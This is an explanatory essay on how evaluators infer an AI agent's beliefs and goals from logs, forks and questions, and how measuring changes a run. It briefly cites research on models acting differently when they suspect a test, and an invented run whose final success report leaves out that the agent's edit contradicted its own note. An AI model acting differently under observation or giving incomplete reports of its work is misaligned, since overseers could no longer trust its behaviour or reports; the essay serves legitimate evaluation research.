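# Reading an AI agent's beliefs, goals and capabilities from the records of its run

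## What an agent run leaves on record

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model specifies, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. Companies sell agents that write code and deal with customers, and a single job can take a few actions or thousands. The people who test and supervise agents usually want to know whether the job got done, and also what the agent took to be true while it worked, what it was trying to bring about, and what it could have done if it had tried.

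An evaluator can put such questions to the agent, or can look at what the agent left behind. Social scientists have long had the same choice with people. Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest argued in *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966) that interviews and questionnaires can disturb the people who answer them, and they collected ways of measuring from traces. In their best-known example, worn floor tiles in front of a museum exhibit show how popular the exhibit is, and nobody has to ask a visitor anything. The disturbance has a name, reactivity: a change that the act of measuring brings about in the thing measured. Webb and his co-authors wanted traces to supplement interviews rather than replace them, because traces have errors of their own. (Tiles also wear out because they lie near a door.)

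A runtime artefact is any record that a run produces without an evaluator asking the agent for it. How much an artefact can show depends a good deal on how it was produced.

### How an agent works

A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from the first input until the agent stops. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, executes its actions and records the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is built around a loop.

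1. The harness puts together a text from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. This text is the context.
2. The model reads the context and produces an output, which is either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model asked for a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the request and its result to the context.
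4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final message.

Codex sends the whole conversation with every request. The model keeps no separate memory between steps, so its only information about earlier steps is in the context or in files it can reopen. Each context begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An evaluator who saves the latest context therefore has nearly the whole trajectory, the ordered sequence of inputs, outputs, actions and results in the run.

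That holds only until the context passes a certain length. Bolin explains that Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The latest context no longer contains the early steps as they happened, so an evaluator who wants them needs a log made at the time.

### An invented run

A small made-up case will make the rest easier to follow. A coding agent has to repair a program in which one test fails.

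1. The harness gives the model its task: the test of due dates fails; find the cause and fix it.
2. The agent runs the failing test. The error output mentions two files, parser.py and date.py.
3. The agent writes a line in its notes file: parser.py is at fault.
4. The agent opens date.py.
5. The agent edits date.py. It has not opened parser.py, and it never does.
6. The agent runs the failing test again, and the test passes.
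7. The agent runs the full test suite, and every test passes.
8. The agent reports success and stops.

The note at step 3 is hard to reconcile with the edit at step 5, and the final report at step 8 mentions neither.

### Who writes each record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and labels each item with the component that produces it. These labels are useful because most runs mix the work of several parties.

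| Artefact | Who writes it | Who can alter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task instructions | The user or the author of the test | The same people, and the agent if the instructions sit in a file it can edit |
| Assembled context | The harness, from parts that several parties supply | The harness and the model's provider |
| Reasoning text | The model | The provider, which may pass on a summary or nothing |
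| Tool calls | The model; the harness logs them | The operator of the harness |
| Tool results | The tool | Whoever controls the tool or the data it reads, which can include the agent |
| File changes | The agent and every program it starts | Anyone with write access, including the agent |
| Notes and memory files | Mostly the agent, sometimes the harness or the user | All three |
| Messages to other agents | The sending agent | The operator of the channel and anyone who can write to it |
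| Timing and token counts | The harness and the provider | The harness operator and the provider |
| Grading | Test code, another model or a person | The evaluator |

A record that the agent can write to is weaker evidence about the agent than a record that it cannot.

Of all the records of a run, evaluators most easily take the assembled context for granted. In Codex, OpenAI's server supplies a system message. The Codex program adds general instructions, the list of tools and a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command may touch). The user's configuration can add more instructions, followed by the working folder, the type of command shell and finally the user's request. Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing exactly what an agent saw can be hard when its context comes from so many places. In the invented run, an evaluator would need that context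 to tell whether the agent worked out its note about parser.py from the error output or repeated a claim from an instruction file.

Some tools log the context directly. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework that saves the complete context before each model call, along with every tool call and every change to the agent's files. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the input messages, available tools, output and number of retries for each model call (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.event*). By default, it keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error, so an evaluator who wants all of them has to turn that on before the run (UK AISI, *Log Files*).

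Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what a model writes before its answer or action. Outsiders often can't read it. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that users of Claude models receive a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. No setting returns the original. The conversation also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's server decrypts when it builds the next prompt. Codex similarly provides a readable summary beside an encrypted item. An outside evaluator of these systems therefore sees at most a summary, while the model's next step can depend on the full reasoning.

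Tool calls come closest to a plain account of what the agent did, since the harness logs the commands it executes. But they are coarse. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that the smallest unit in a trajectory is a single action, so when an agent runs a script, the trajectory contains the command but not the files the script opens. The paper adds that an agent's reports on itself are evidence only as far as the agent is cooperative. The paper's system monitors the agent from outside, logging the files, programs and network connections that the operating system handles.

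The two kinds of log can appear inconsistent. In the invented run, the agent's tool calls never open parser.py, but the test at step 2 presumably loads it, so an operating system log would show a program reading parser.py before the agent had mentioned it. An evaluator needs the tool calls to find out whether the agent looked at the file, because the system log records what the agent's programs touched.

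A third party may hold another copy of the record. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the company that deploys an agent and the companies whose tools it uses should each keep activity logs. They suggest that the deployer's log would show more about how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and the tool provider's log more about the effects of the tool itself. An evaluator could also compare the two logs.

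Files contain the result of the agent's work, which can differ from the agent's account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. At step 8 of the invented run, the agent's report of success is part of the transcript, while the outcome is the state of the program.

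Notes and memory files are hard to interpret because they influence an agent's behavior as well as record it. Some harnesses carry stored notes from one conversation to the next, and Hagar measured how strongly such notes steer an agent. Over 3,000 trials with six models and fixed search results, a stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. So an evaluator who finds a note has to check when the agent wrote it and when it came back into the context. Chan and colleagues list memory management among the things worth logging.

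When several agents work together, their messages form another record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, treats logging between agents as a separate category because a log of model and tool calls alone can miss one agent handing work to another. The survey also includes permissions among the things a log may contain. Permissions matter when interpreting what an agent didn't do. If the harness had barred the agent from parser.py, the fact that it never opened the file would reveal nothing about what it thought was wrong.

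Timing and token counts (a token is the unit of text, often a piece of a word, that a model reads and writes) are useful because the agent does not write them and can affect them only by working slowly or at length. They also reveal a little of what providers hide. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning even when it returns none, so the bill for a step roughly shows how much the model reasoned there.

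Grading comes last, and it can also contain mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues checked τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents act as airline customer service, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Some tasks contradicted the policy the agent had to follow, some gave ambiguous instructions, and others had database or grading errors. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They ask that logs include the grader's input, the rules it applied and its decision. Evaluators can also change scores later. UK AISI explains that Inspect's function for this keeps the old value and has fields for who made the change and why.

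### Belief, goal and capability as patterns

An observer has to infer the agent's beliefs and goals, because none of these records contains them. The inference needs definitions of "belief" and "goal" that refer to behaviour. Using the words this way doesn't imply any view on whether the agent experiences anything.

An agent believes a claim if, across situations where the claim's truth matters to its task, it acts in the way that would serve the task if the claim were true. An agent that believes parser.py is at fault will tend to open parser.py, change it, and look there again if the test still fails. An agent's stated belief is what it answers when asked, while an inferred belief is what an observer concludes from its actions, and the two may differ. The note at step 3 falls between them because the agent wrote the claim down without being asked.

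A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions tend to bring about, even when circumstances change. If someone blocks the usual route and the agent finds another way to the same outcome, there is more reason to call that outcome its goal.

A capability is a result that the agent can achieve at some stated rate when it tries, with a given harness, set of tools and budget. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish capability from a test score because the score is too high when an agent finds the answers online and too low when it lacks a tool it needs.

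All of these definitions concern what an agent would do across many situations, most of which never occur. A model given the same text twice may act differently, so Hagar treats a single run as one draw from a distribution and repeats each condition. One run is therefore weak evidence for a pattern, though it can be decent evidence against one.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to infer separately. If the agent edited date.py to repair the cause of the failure, the edit suggests that it believed date.py was at fault, whatever it wrote in its note. If it was only trying to make the test pass, the edit is compatible with the note. An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent's goal to infer its belief from the edit.

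### Measuring without interrupting

How a measurement reaches the agent matters because measuring can change the agent's behavior, an effect called reactivity. For agents, one can define the absence of reactivity exactly, because the agent's loop has few places where a disturbance could go unnoticed.

Suppose an evaluator makes a measurement $M$ after step $s$. Let $h_s$ be everything that has happened in the run up to then. For a later step $t$, let $C_t$ be the agent's context and $E_t$ its environment, meaning everything that its tools can reach: files, running programs, outside services, the clock, the remaining budget. The measurement is non-interrupting if, for every $t > s$,

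$$P(C_t, E_t \mid h_s, M) = P(C_t, E_t \mid h_s, \text{no } M).$$

The definition requires that, at every later step, the agent's context and environment have the same distribution as they would have had without the measurement. It is stated in terms of distributions because the model chooses its outputs partly at random. Two runs that continue from the same point will usually diverge even if neither is measured, so a difference between one measured run and one unmeasured run does not show that the measurement had an effect.

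A measurement does not count as non-interrupting if it leaves an extra file in the agent's folder, even if the agent never opens the file. A non-interrupting measurement can still be quite wrong about what the agent believes. The condition applies only to a single run, so a measurement still meets it if a developer later trains a new model on the logs, even though that training may well change how the new model behaves.

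Reading the record meets the condition if the agent cannot detect the recording. TRACE hides its logger from the agent for this purpose. A hidden logger could still be detectable if it slowed the agent down. Bühler and colleagues checked for this and found no significant difference in the agent's running time with and without monitoring (p-values of 0.16 or more). That is reassuring, but finding no difference in one quantity is much weaker evidence than showing that whole distributions match. The condition also assumes that nobody acts on what they read during the run. The real-time monitoring that Chan and colleagues describe lets a deployer step in when it flags something, which would interrupt the run.

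An evaluator can also copy the agent's context, and its environment if needed, then question the copy and discard it afterwards. Such a copy is called a fork. Because the model works from whatever context it receives, questioning the fork does not affect the original run, provided that the fork cannot change any file or service the original uses and that its answer never reaches the original. However, the fork's answer comes from a slightly different state than the one the evaluator wanted to know about, because the fork's context now includes the question.

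An in-line question, which the evaluator puts to the agent during the run and leaves in its context, necessarily fails the test, because the question and answer become part of $C_t$ at the next step and stay there unless something removes them. An experiment would have to show whether the agent then acts differently, but there is reason to expect that it sometimes will, because *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a language model's earlier answers shape its later ones. If an evaluator had asked the invented agent after step 3 which file was to blame, the model's context would have contained a second statement about parser.py when it chose which file to open.

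## How a question asked during a run changes the run

An in-line question and its answer both stay in the agent's context. Suppose an evaluator asks the hypothetical agent after step 3 which file is at fault, and it answers "parser.py". The agent may still open date.py next, but the model chooses that action from a context that now includes the question and answer.

At step $t$, the model draws its output $o_t$ from a distribution $P(o_t \mid C_t)$ that depends on the context $C_t$. After a question $q$ and an answer $a$, it draws from $P(o_t \mid C_t, q, a)$ instead, because it has no separate channel for text that it should read once and then disregard. A small change can grow when a different action returns a different tool result, which also stays in the context. If the agent copies its answer into its notes file, deleting the exchange from the context no longer undoes the change.

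The exchange can change the run in at least four ways. First, it can direct the agent's attention. The error output in the invented run mentions two files, and a question about the faulty one gives the model a reason to compare them just when it was about to open one. An agent that may use tools before it answers might open parser.py to reply, and would then know something it never learned in the original run.

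The agent can also stick to its answer in later outputs because the answer is in its context, whether or not it was right. It can infer from a question that somebody is testing it, since few users interrupt a coding agent to ask for the probability that a given file is at fault. Every exchange also uses tokens, time and, in some harnesses, one of a limited number of steps. In Codex, it brings the conversation slightly closer to the length at which Codex shortens it.

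A question may rescue one run by making the agent look again and spoil another by prompting a hasty answer. The average over many runs can hide both effects.

### How one answer affects the next

*Written Once, Read Differently* isolates the effect of committing to an answer. It uses six yes/no questions about each of 120 entities, such as chess, and pairs each entity's questions in both orders, for 3,600 ordered pairs. Each conversation contains the first question, a ready-made answer in the model's own turn, and then the second question. For example, a model whose earlier turn says that chess is a sport might then be asked whether chess is mainly a hobby.

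The paper compares the model's second answer when the ready-made answer is Yes with its second answer when it is No. Write $L_{\text{Yes}}$ for the log-odds of a Yes to the second question after a ready-made Yes, that is, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Write $L_{\text{No}}$ for the same quantity after a ready-made No. The effect of the first answer is

$$\kappa = L_{\text{Yes}} - L_{\text{No}}.$$

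The two conversations differ in only one token, a word about a different question, so only that token can explain a difference in the probability of a second Yes. The shift was large for a single word, averaging 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of 22 open-weight models and 0.71 in the other, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters.

The direction of the shift is harder to deal with than its size. In 15 of the 22 models, an earlier Yes made a later Yes less likely in most pairs. (The two answers can still be consistent, because calling chess a sport is a reason not to call it a hobby.) In one model, the direction depended on the role that the system prompt assigned. The first answer made the same second answer more likely in 12% of pairs when the model was told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant. An evaluator therefore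 can't measure the effect once and subtract it from later results.

Someone with access to the model's activations might try to suppress the effect instead. *Written Once, Read Differently* traces it to a single direction in those activations, and removing that direction over a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model. But even the gentlest version of the method also reversed more than a tenth of the answers to standalone questions in three of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions). The experiments also didn't cover tasks where an agent has to stay consistent from step to step, which make up most of what agents do.

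The design is also limited because it compares Yes with No but never compares either with not asking the question. If both answers moved the model equally far from where it would have been without the question, $\kappa$ would be zero even though the question had an effect. The answers were also inserted, and a model may respond differently to an answer it worked out itself.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared asking models to rate their confidence with not asking. In their main experiments, 30 models answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. When the researchers dropped the request for a rating from the multiple-choice and similar tasks, accuracy stayed the same and the answer probabilities changed little. In the instruction-tuned models, no tested quantity changed significantly.

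That result is reassuring only for a narrow case. The models wrote the rating after the answer, in the same response, so the request for a rating could have influenced the answer, but the rating itself could not. There was also no later step for the rating to influence. An agent that rates its confidence at step 3 has that rating in its context at step 4, so its situation is closer to the one in *Written Once, Read Differently*.

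### Beliefs written into the prompt

Two studies of games test whether the effect extends from a model's words to its actions. Both compare the model's play with and without explicit beliefs in its prompt.

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the party game Werewolf, in which a hidden minority kills other players at night and the whole group votes by day on whom to expel. One model played all nine seats, three of them as werewolves. A separate rule-based program estimated each player's likely role from the game's events. In 200 games, the agents' prompts included a summary of these estimates, described as a subjective signal. In another 200 games with the same random seeds, the prompts had the same layout but left out the estimates.

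In 200 matched pairs of games, the villagers' side won 41 games without the estimates and 78 with them. It won only with the estimates in 58 pairs and only without them in 21, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.001).

The other conditions don't fit well with the idea that the estimates helped the villagers spot werewolves. The villagers' side won 25.3% of games when only it had the estimates, and 31.3% when only the werewolves had them. The agents also chose the player the estimates ranked highest only about 21% of the time. Gao and colleagues leave the mechanism open, which seems right.

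If an agent's next action doesn't match the belief it stated when asked, the answer may still have affected the run. In Werewolf, players' actions mostly did not match their written estimates, yet the win rate nearly doubled when they made them. The estimates may have helped partly by making players more cautious. The witch, who can poison another player once suspicion is strong enough, did so in 29 games without the estimates but only 11 with them, and her wrong choices fell from 22 to 4. These counts are small, and poisonings are too rare to explain the whole change in wins.

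In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to recover the model's own beliefs about hidden facts such as an opponent's card or habits. They then wrote these beliefs into the model's prompt. Across three games and three open-weight models, this substantially changed the probabilities of the models' actions but did not reliably improve their payoffs.

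In a sense the prompt contained nothing new, since the probe had already found the information inside the model. The probe had learned from the true answers, though, so it may pick up information that the model carries but doesn't use. Putting the belief into words was enough to change play. An in-line question does something similar when it gets an agent to say what it was about to act on.

In the games with two actions, A and B, the models leaned towards A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply to the opponent, but gave B much less when B was the best reply. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this difference. Asking an agent a question during a run could similarly hide a weakness that the evaluator set out to find.

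Both studies inserted beliefs into the agent's context instead of asking it for them. When Sobotka and colleagues did ask the models for the hidden facts, the answers were less accurate than the probe's readings in four of five comparisons. An in-line question would often leave a less accurate belief in the context than the ones these experiments inserted, so asking may not produce even the modest benefits they found.

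### What happened when people were asked

Experimental economists have already faced this problem. They often ask players to state their beliefs during a game, then use the answers to explain the players' moves. This works only if asking doesn't change the moves. Rutström and Wilcox (2009) tested that assumption in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs* and found that it sometimes fails.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008) describe the experiment in detail in a draft of the same title. Two players play 36 rounds together. In each round, the row player chooses up or down while the column player chooses left or right. The row player earns $3.80 for up against left, 20 cents for down against right, and nothing otherwise. In the other two cases, the column player earns 20 cents. The row player therefore has one large prize to aim for, which the column player has good reason to withhold.

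In 46 pairs, the players stated before each round how many chances in ten they gave to a particular choice by their partner. They received up to 10 cents for accuracy under a scoring rule, a payment formula meant to make honest answers the most profitable ones. If $B$ is the stated probability of left, and $l$ is 1 when the partner plays left and 0 otherwise, the row player's payment in dollars is

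$$0.1\,[1 - (B - l)^2].$$

Players in another 46 pairs simply guessed their partner's next choice, with no reward. A further 40 pairs got no question.

The scoring rule changed how row players moved in the first 12 rounds (p = 0.04 on one test and 0.055 on another), but the difference was no longer detectable in the last 12. It was also undetectable when averaged over all 36 rounds (p-values above 0.6), so someone who compared only whole-game averages would have wrongly concluded that asking did not affect play. Column players showed no significant change at any stage, and simple guessing produced no significant change in either role.

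The early change also affected what an observer would conclude about the players' beliefs. Rutström and Wilcox fitted a statistical model to the row players' moves to estimate their starting beliefs. Row players who were not asked a question moved as if their partners had an 89% chance of choosing left in the first round, although the partners chose it 40% of the time. Those with the scoring rule moved as if the chance were 45%, and their partners chose left 35% of the time. The 89% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 29 points, but the difference between the groups was significant. Players without a question needed perhaps twenty rounds to catch up. An experimenter who had studied only the players with the scoring rule would have concluded that people start with realistic expectations, without seeing that the questions had helped to create them.

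Stated beliefs were about as informative as beliefs inferred from players' actions, with a slight lead for inference, so asking brought no clear gain in return for the disturbance. Among row players with the scoring rule, stated beliefs correlated with the players' choices at 0.21 on average. Beliefs inferred from the history of play reached 0.27 with a simple model and 0.29 with a more flexible one. Only the gap between stated beliefs and the flexible model had much statistical support, and how much depended on the test. For changes of move from one round to the next, stated beliefs did about as well as the flexible model and better than the simple one.

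Other experiments with people have had mixed results on whether asking a question changes how they play. Rutström and Wilcox cite four research groups that found effects and three that didn't. Rachel Croson's work, one of the four, found effects even when guesses weren't rewarded. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that some of the null results came from experiments that were too small, or games that were too symmetric, to reveal a change. They also conjecture that a question affects play when a player's quick inclination conflicts with what the player would conclude on reflection. The row player's $3.80 prize creates such a conflict.

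It would be a stretch to apply findings about students in South Carolina directly to language models. Still, the conjecture suggests looking at steps where an agent's likely next action differs from what it would choose after thinking. Step 4 of the invented run, where the agent ignores its own note, could be one such step.

### A measure of reactivity

Under the earlier definition, a measurement is either non-interrupting or it isn't, and an in-line question always interrupts. A useful measure has to quantify how much the question changes the rest of the run.

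Let $T$ be everything that the agent does after step $s$, together with every later state of its environment, leaving out the question and answer themselves. (Otherwise any question at all would count as a large change.) Write $P_0$ for the distribution of $T$ without the question and $P_q$ for its distribution with it, both starting from the same history. Reactivity is the difference between these distributions. One way to put a number on it is the total variation distance, which Sobotka and colleagues use to compare single actions:

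$$R = \max_A \left| P_q(T \in A) - P_0(T \in A) \right|.$$

Here $A$ is any property a trajectory either has or lacks, such as "the agent opens parser.py" or "the final tests pass". $R$ is the largest change the question makes to the probability of any such property. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when an observer could always tell from the rest of the run whether the question was asked.

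Nobody can compute $R$ directly for a long run, because there are too many possible trajectories. But for any property of a run, the difference the question makes to the share of runs with that property is a lower bound on $R$. Suppose the question raises the share of runs in which the invented agent opens parser.py first from 50% to 80%, but leaves its success rate at 60%. Then $R$ is at least 0.30. The unchanged success rate is consistent with this, because it shows only that $R$ is at least 0.

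An unchanged success rate is poor evidence that a run was undisturbed. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing* compared agent trajectories and found 522 differences, while the mean pass rate moved by only 0.3 percentage points. Part of any such count is chance variation between runs, but someone who read only the pass rates would have had no reason to look for differences. The success rate matters most to someone who wants the job done, but a reader who wants to know what the agent believed needs to see the steps it took, which can change a great deal without affecting the result.

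### The experiment

None of the studies above asks a working agent about its beliefs partway through a long job and compares the rest of the run with undisturbed runs. The Werewolf agents come nearest, with some 59 decisions per game among nine players, but nobody questioned them. The experiment itself is simple to describe:

1. Run the agent to step $s$, then save its context and its environment.
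2. Start many runs from that saved state, and assign each at random to one of three conditions: no question, the belief question, or an unrelated question of equal length.
3. Let every run continue to its end with the same tools and budget.
4. Remove the questions and answers from the logs, then compare the later actions and outcomes.

Comparing runs with the belief question to runs without a question gives the total effect of asking, which an evaluator who plans to ask needs to know. Runs with an unrelated question help explain that effect. If the unrelated question changes the run as much as the belief question does, the interruption is probably responsible, through the extra text, the budget it uses up or the hint that the agent is being tested. If only the belief question changes the run, what it asks about matters.

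The condition without a question is still necessary, because unrelated text can also affect the model. Zhang and colleagues put irrelevant sentences before some of their tasks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The models then reported higher confidence, and their reports matched the probabilities behind their answers less closely. It is safer to use several unrelated questions, in case one has an unusual effect. Their answers should be about as long as the answers to the belief question, since answers also stay in the context.

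How many runs does this take? Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of runs without a question, and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 50%. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs in each condition. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. That gives

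$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385.$$

The three conditions together need 1,155 runs. If the evaluator tests all three pairs of conditions and tightens the significance level to correct for multiple tests, the number of runs per condition rises to about 513.

The required number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Change in the share of runs | Runs per condition |
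| --- | --- |
| Success falls from 60% to 40% | 95 |
| Success falls from 60% to 50% | 385 |
| Success falls from 60% to 55% | 1,531 |
| Opening parser.py first rises from 50% to 80% | 36 |

The last row shows the advantage of measuring behavior soon after the question. If the agent's next few actions change a lot, three dozen runs per condition may be enough to detect an effect that would not show up in hundreds of success scores. Rutström and Wilcox found the same advantage when planning their experiment. They simulated two different kinds of learner, and a test on row players' moves over the whole game had an 18% chance of detecting the difference, while a test on the first third had an 84% chance. The evaluator should choose such measures before looking at the results, because a search through hundreds of features will turn up a few that differ by luck.

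A more general method is to train a classifier on some of the runs to guess whether each contained the question, and then test it on the rest. If the two conditions are equally common and the classifier is right with probability $c$ on new runs, $R$ is at least $2c - 1$. A classifier that is right 70% of the time therefore shows a reactivity of at least 0.40, apart from sampling error. A classifier that does no better than chance is much weaker evidence that reactivity is low, since the classifier may just be bad. The classifier's input must exclude traces of the exchange, such as a later message that begins "As I said".

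If every run starts from the same saved state, these figures apply only to that state. The effect may differ at another step or on another task, so it makes sense to spread the runs over many tasks and test every condition on each. Comparing conditions within each task keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from obscuring the effect. Gao and colleagues similarly used the same random seeds for both of their main conditions.

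A test that finds no fall in the success rate does not show that there was none. About 1,645 runs per condition are needed, at the same level and power, to show that a question changes the success rate by less than 5 percentage points in either direction when the true rate is 60% with and without it. For agents that work for hours, those runs may cost more than the evaluation itself. An evaluator who can't afford them can still ask in-line questions, but has little basis for treating the rest of the run as normal.

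### Being watched without being asked

Reading the log avoids these effects, provided that it doesn't change the agent's context or environment. The agent may still have reasons to think that somebody is watching. Its instructions may mention monitoring, or the task may look artificial, with a company nobody has heard of and a database of five customers.

In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used probes to find activations associated with awareness of a test in open-weight reasoning models, then pushed the models towards or away from that state. This changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests and went along with stereotypes. The size and direction of the change differed between models, so we can't assume that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test.

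An agent's behaviour can be unrepresentative even when the measurement leaves the run undisturbed. If the wording of a task makes an agent suspect a test, it will suspect one whether or not a hidden logger is running. The logger is non-interrupting and doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but the run may still be a poor guide to how the agent treats a real customer, because the agent was responding to the test.

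The effect of being observed is easier to study in agents than in people, because somebody has to observe people even to find out how they act when unobserved. With an agent, the harness can log every run identically while the experimenter varies only what the agent reads. Some runs could include a sentence saying that engineers will review the work, others a sentence of equal length about something else, and others no extra sentence. The sample sizes above apply here too. I would be more suspicious of a condition that promises the agent complete privacy, since people rarely write that in a real task.

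Changing the activations directly, as Abdelnabi and Salem did, avoids wording that could make the agent suspect a test, but it may alter more than the agent's awareness of a test, just as removing the commitment direction altered answers unrelated to commitment. Suspicion also affects the three-way experiment on questions if the belief question sounds like an examiner's and the unrelated one sounds like a user's, because the comparison then mixes the effect of the question's subject with the effect of hinting at a test. Wording both as a user might ("Which file do you think it is?" and "Which version of Python is this?") reduces that problem, though the agent's answer will still be in the context at the next step.

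## Putting the question to a copy of the run

An evaluator can ask a copy of an agent what it believes, so that the question doesn't stay in the original agent's context.

1. Pause the run after step $t$ and save the context $C_t$. Save the environment too if the copy may use tools.
2. Load the saved state into a copy, and add the question $q$ to the end of the copy's context.
3. Record the answer.
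4. Delete the copy, along with anything it wrote.
5. Let the original continue from $C_t$.

In the invented run, an evaluator could do this after step 3 and ask the copy which file is at fault.

Copying also lets an evaluator ask many questions without earlier answers affecting later ones, as they would in-line. The evaluator can put one question to a hundred copies and count the replies, or put ten wordings of it to ten separate copies. If the model's output probabilities are available, a single copy gives the whole distribution $P(a \mid C_t, q)$ over one-word answers $a$.

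### What the copy has to contain

A copy that answers without using tools needs the same model, context and settings as the original. If it can open files or run tests before it answers, it needs the same environment too.

| What to restore | What goes wrong without it | Can an outside evaluator restore it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden reasoning | The copy lacks conclusions that the agent reached but never stated | Only by returning the provider's encrypted version, if the harness saved it |
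| Files | The copy reads an earlier or later version of the work | Yes, with a snapshot from the right step |
| Running programs | A server or debugging session that the agent had open is gone | Only with a snapshot of the machine's memory |
| Outside services | The service has changed since, or the copy changes it for the original | Rarely, though a simulated service can stand in |
| Sampling settings | The copy's answers vary more or less than the original's would | Partly, because some providers fix them |
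| Model version | A different model answers | Only while the provider still offers that version |

An evaluator may have an agent's hidden reasoning but be unable to read it because it is encrypted. A harness that saved the encrypted items from a Claude model or Codex can probably send them back with the question added. An evaluator who has only the readable log must leave them out. The copy then has a record of the agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them, and it may answer with a new reason that happens to fit.

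Even a plain-text record is easy to restore slightly wrong. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, saved and replayed every message of their agents' runs. Their software halted if the program that ran the agent and the program that replayed it split the text into different tokens. An outside audit found that this check didn't prove that a replay matched the original run, because nobody had saved the original tokens. The researchers also compared how often each unmodified model made a certain mistake in the later tests and in the original runs. The comparison exposed a bug in which the software failed to stop at the end of the agent's turn for one model, so an order to act on item d1 came out as "d1user" and counted as a failure.

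### Three studies that questioned copies

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a guessing game. One model secretly chose a target from a list of ten numbers or ten entities, and another tried to identify it with yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model for the index of the target it had selected. They call this method branch-based probing. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to 0, except for some reasoning models whose providers didn't allow it.

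The copies often named a different target from one turn to the next. These are the shares of turns with a change, for models released in 2024 and 2025 and used without extended reasoning:

| Model | Number game | Entity game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

GPT-4o changed its target at some point in every game, although a judge model found no contradictions among its yes/no answers. Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in a hidden goal, but the model may not have had one. A model that never writes its choice down has no record of it in its context, so each copy may pick a target that fits the answers so far because it is asked for one.

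When they tried to fix the problem by training, the copies' answers and the play could improve separately, which makes the answers look even less like a report of what guided the game. They trained another model, with 14 billion parameters, to keep its answer distribution close to the first one it gave. The share of turns with a change fell from 37% to 14%, yet the model still contradicted itself in every game. A different training objective reduced the share of games with contradictions to 14% but left changes in 32% of turns.

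The questions stayed outside the main games, but the opening prompt told the model that a "SUDO USER" would ask for the index of its target and that it had to answer with the index alone. The model therefore had this warning in its context on every turn, which made the measurement reactive by the earlier definition, whether or not the warning changed the play. Without the warning, though, a copy might have refused the question, because the rules told the model to answer only yes or no.

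In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) questioned simulated doctors between appointments. GPT-4o played several specialists who shared a medical record and saw a child with sudden obsessive behaviour after an infection. Real doctors disagree about whether infections cause such cases. The software treats the end of each appointment as a breakpoint, where an experimenter can ask a simulated doctor what it believes, change the evidence or replay what happened. It stores the model's replies and reuses them whenever the prompt and settings are the same.

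The wording of the question strongly affected the stated belief. When the simulated pediatrician had to choose between options such as "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes", it stayed skeptical through the tenth appointment and was neutral at the fifteenth. When asked to list diagnoses and pick the most likely one, the same pediatrician named a syndrome linked to infection at the second appointment. These answers don't quite conflict, since the most likely of ten diagnoses can still be doubtful. The order of appointments also affected the belief. In six orders, each repeated three times, only appointments with a rheumatologist significantly raised the pediatrician's belief in an infectious cause.

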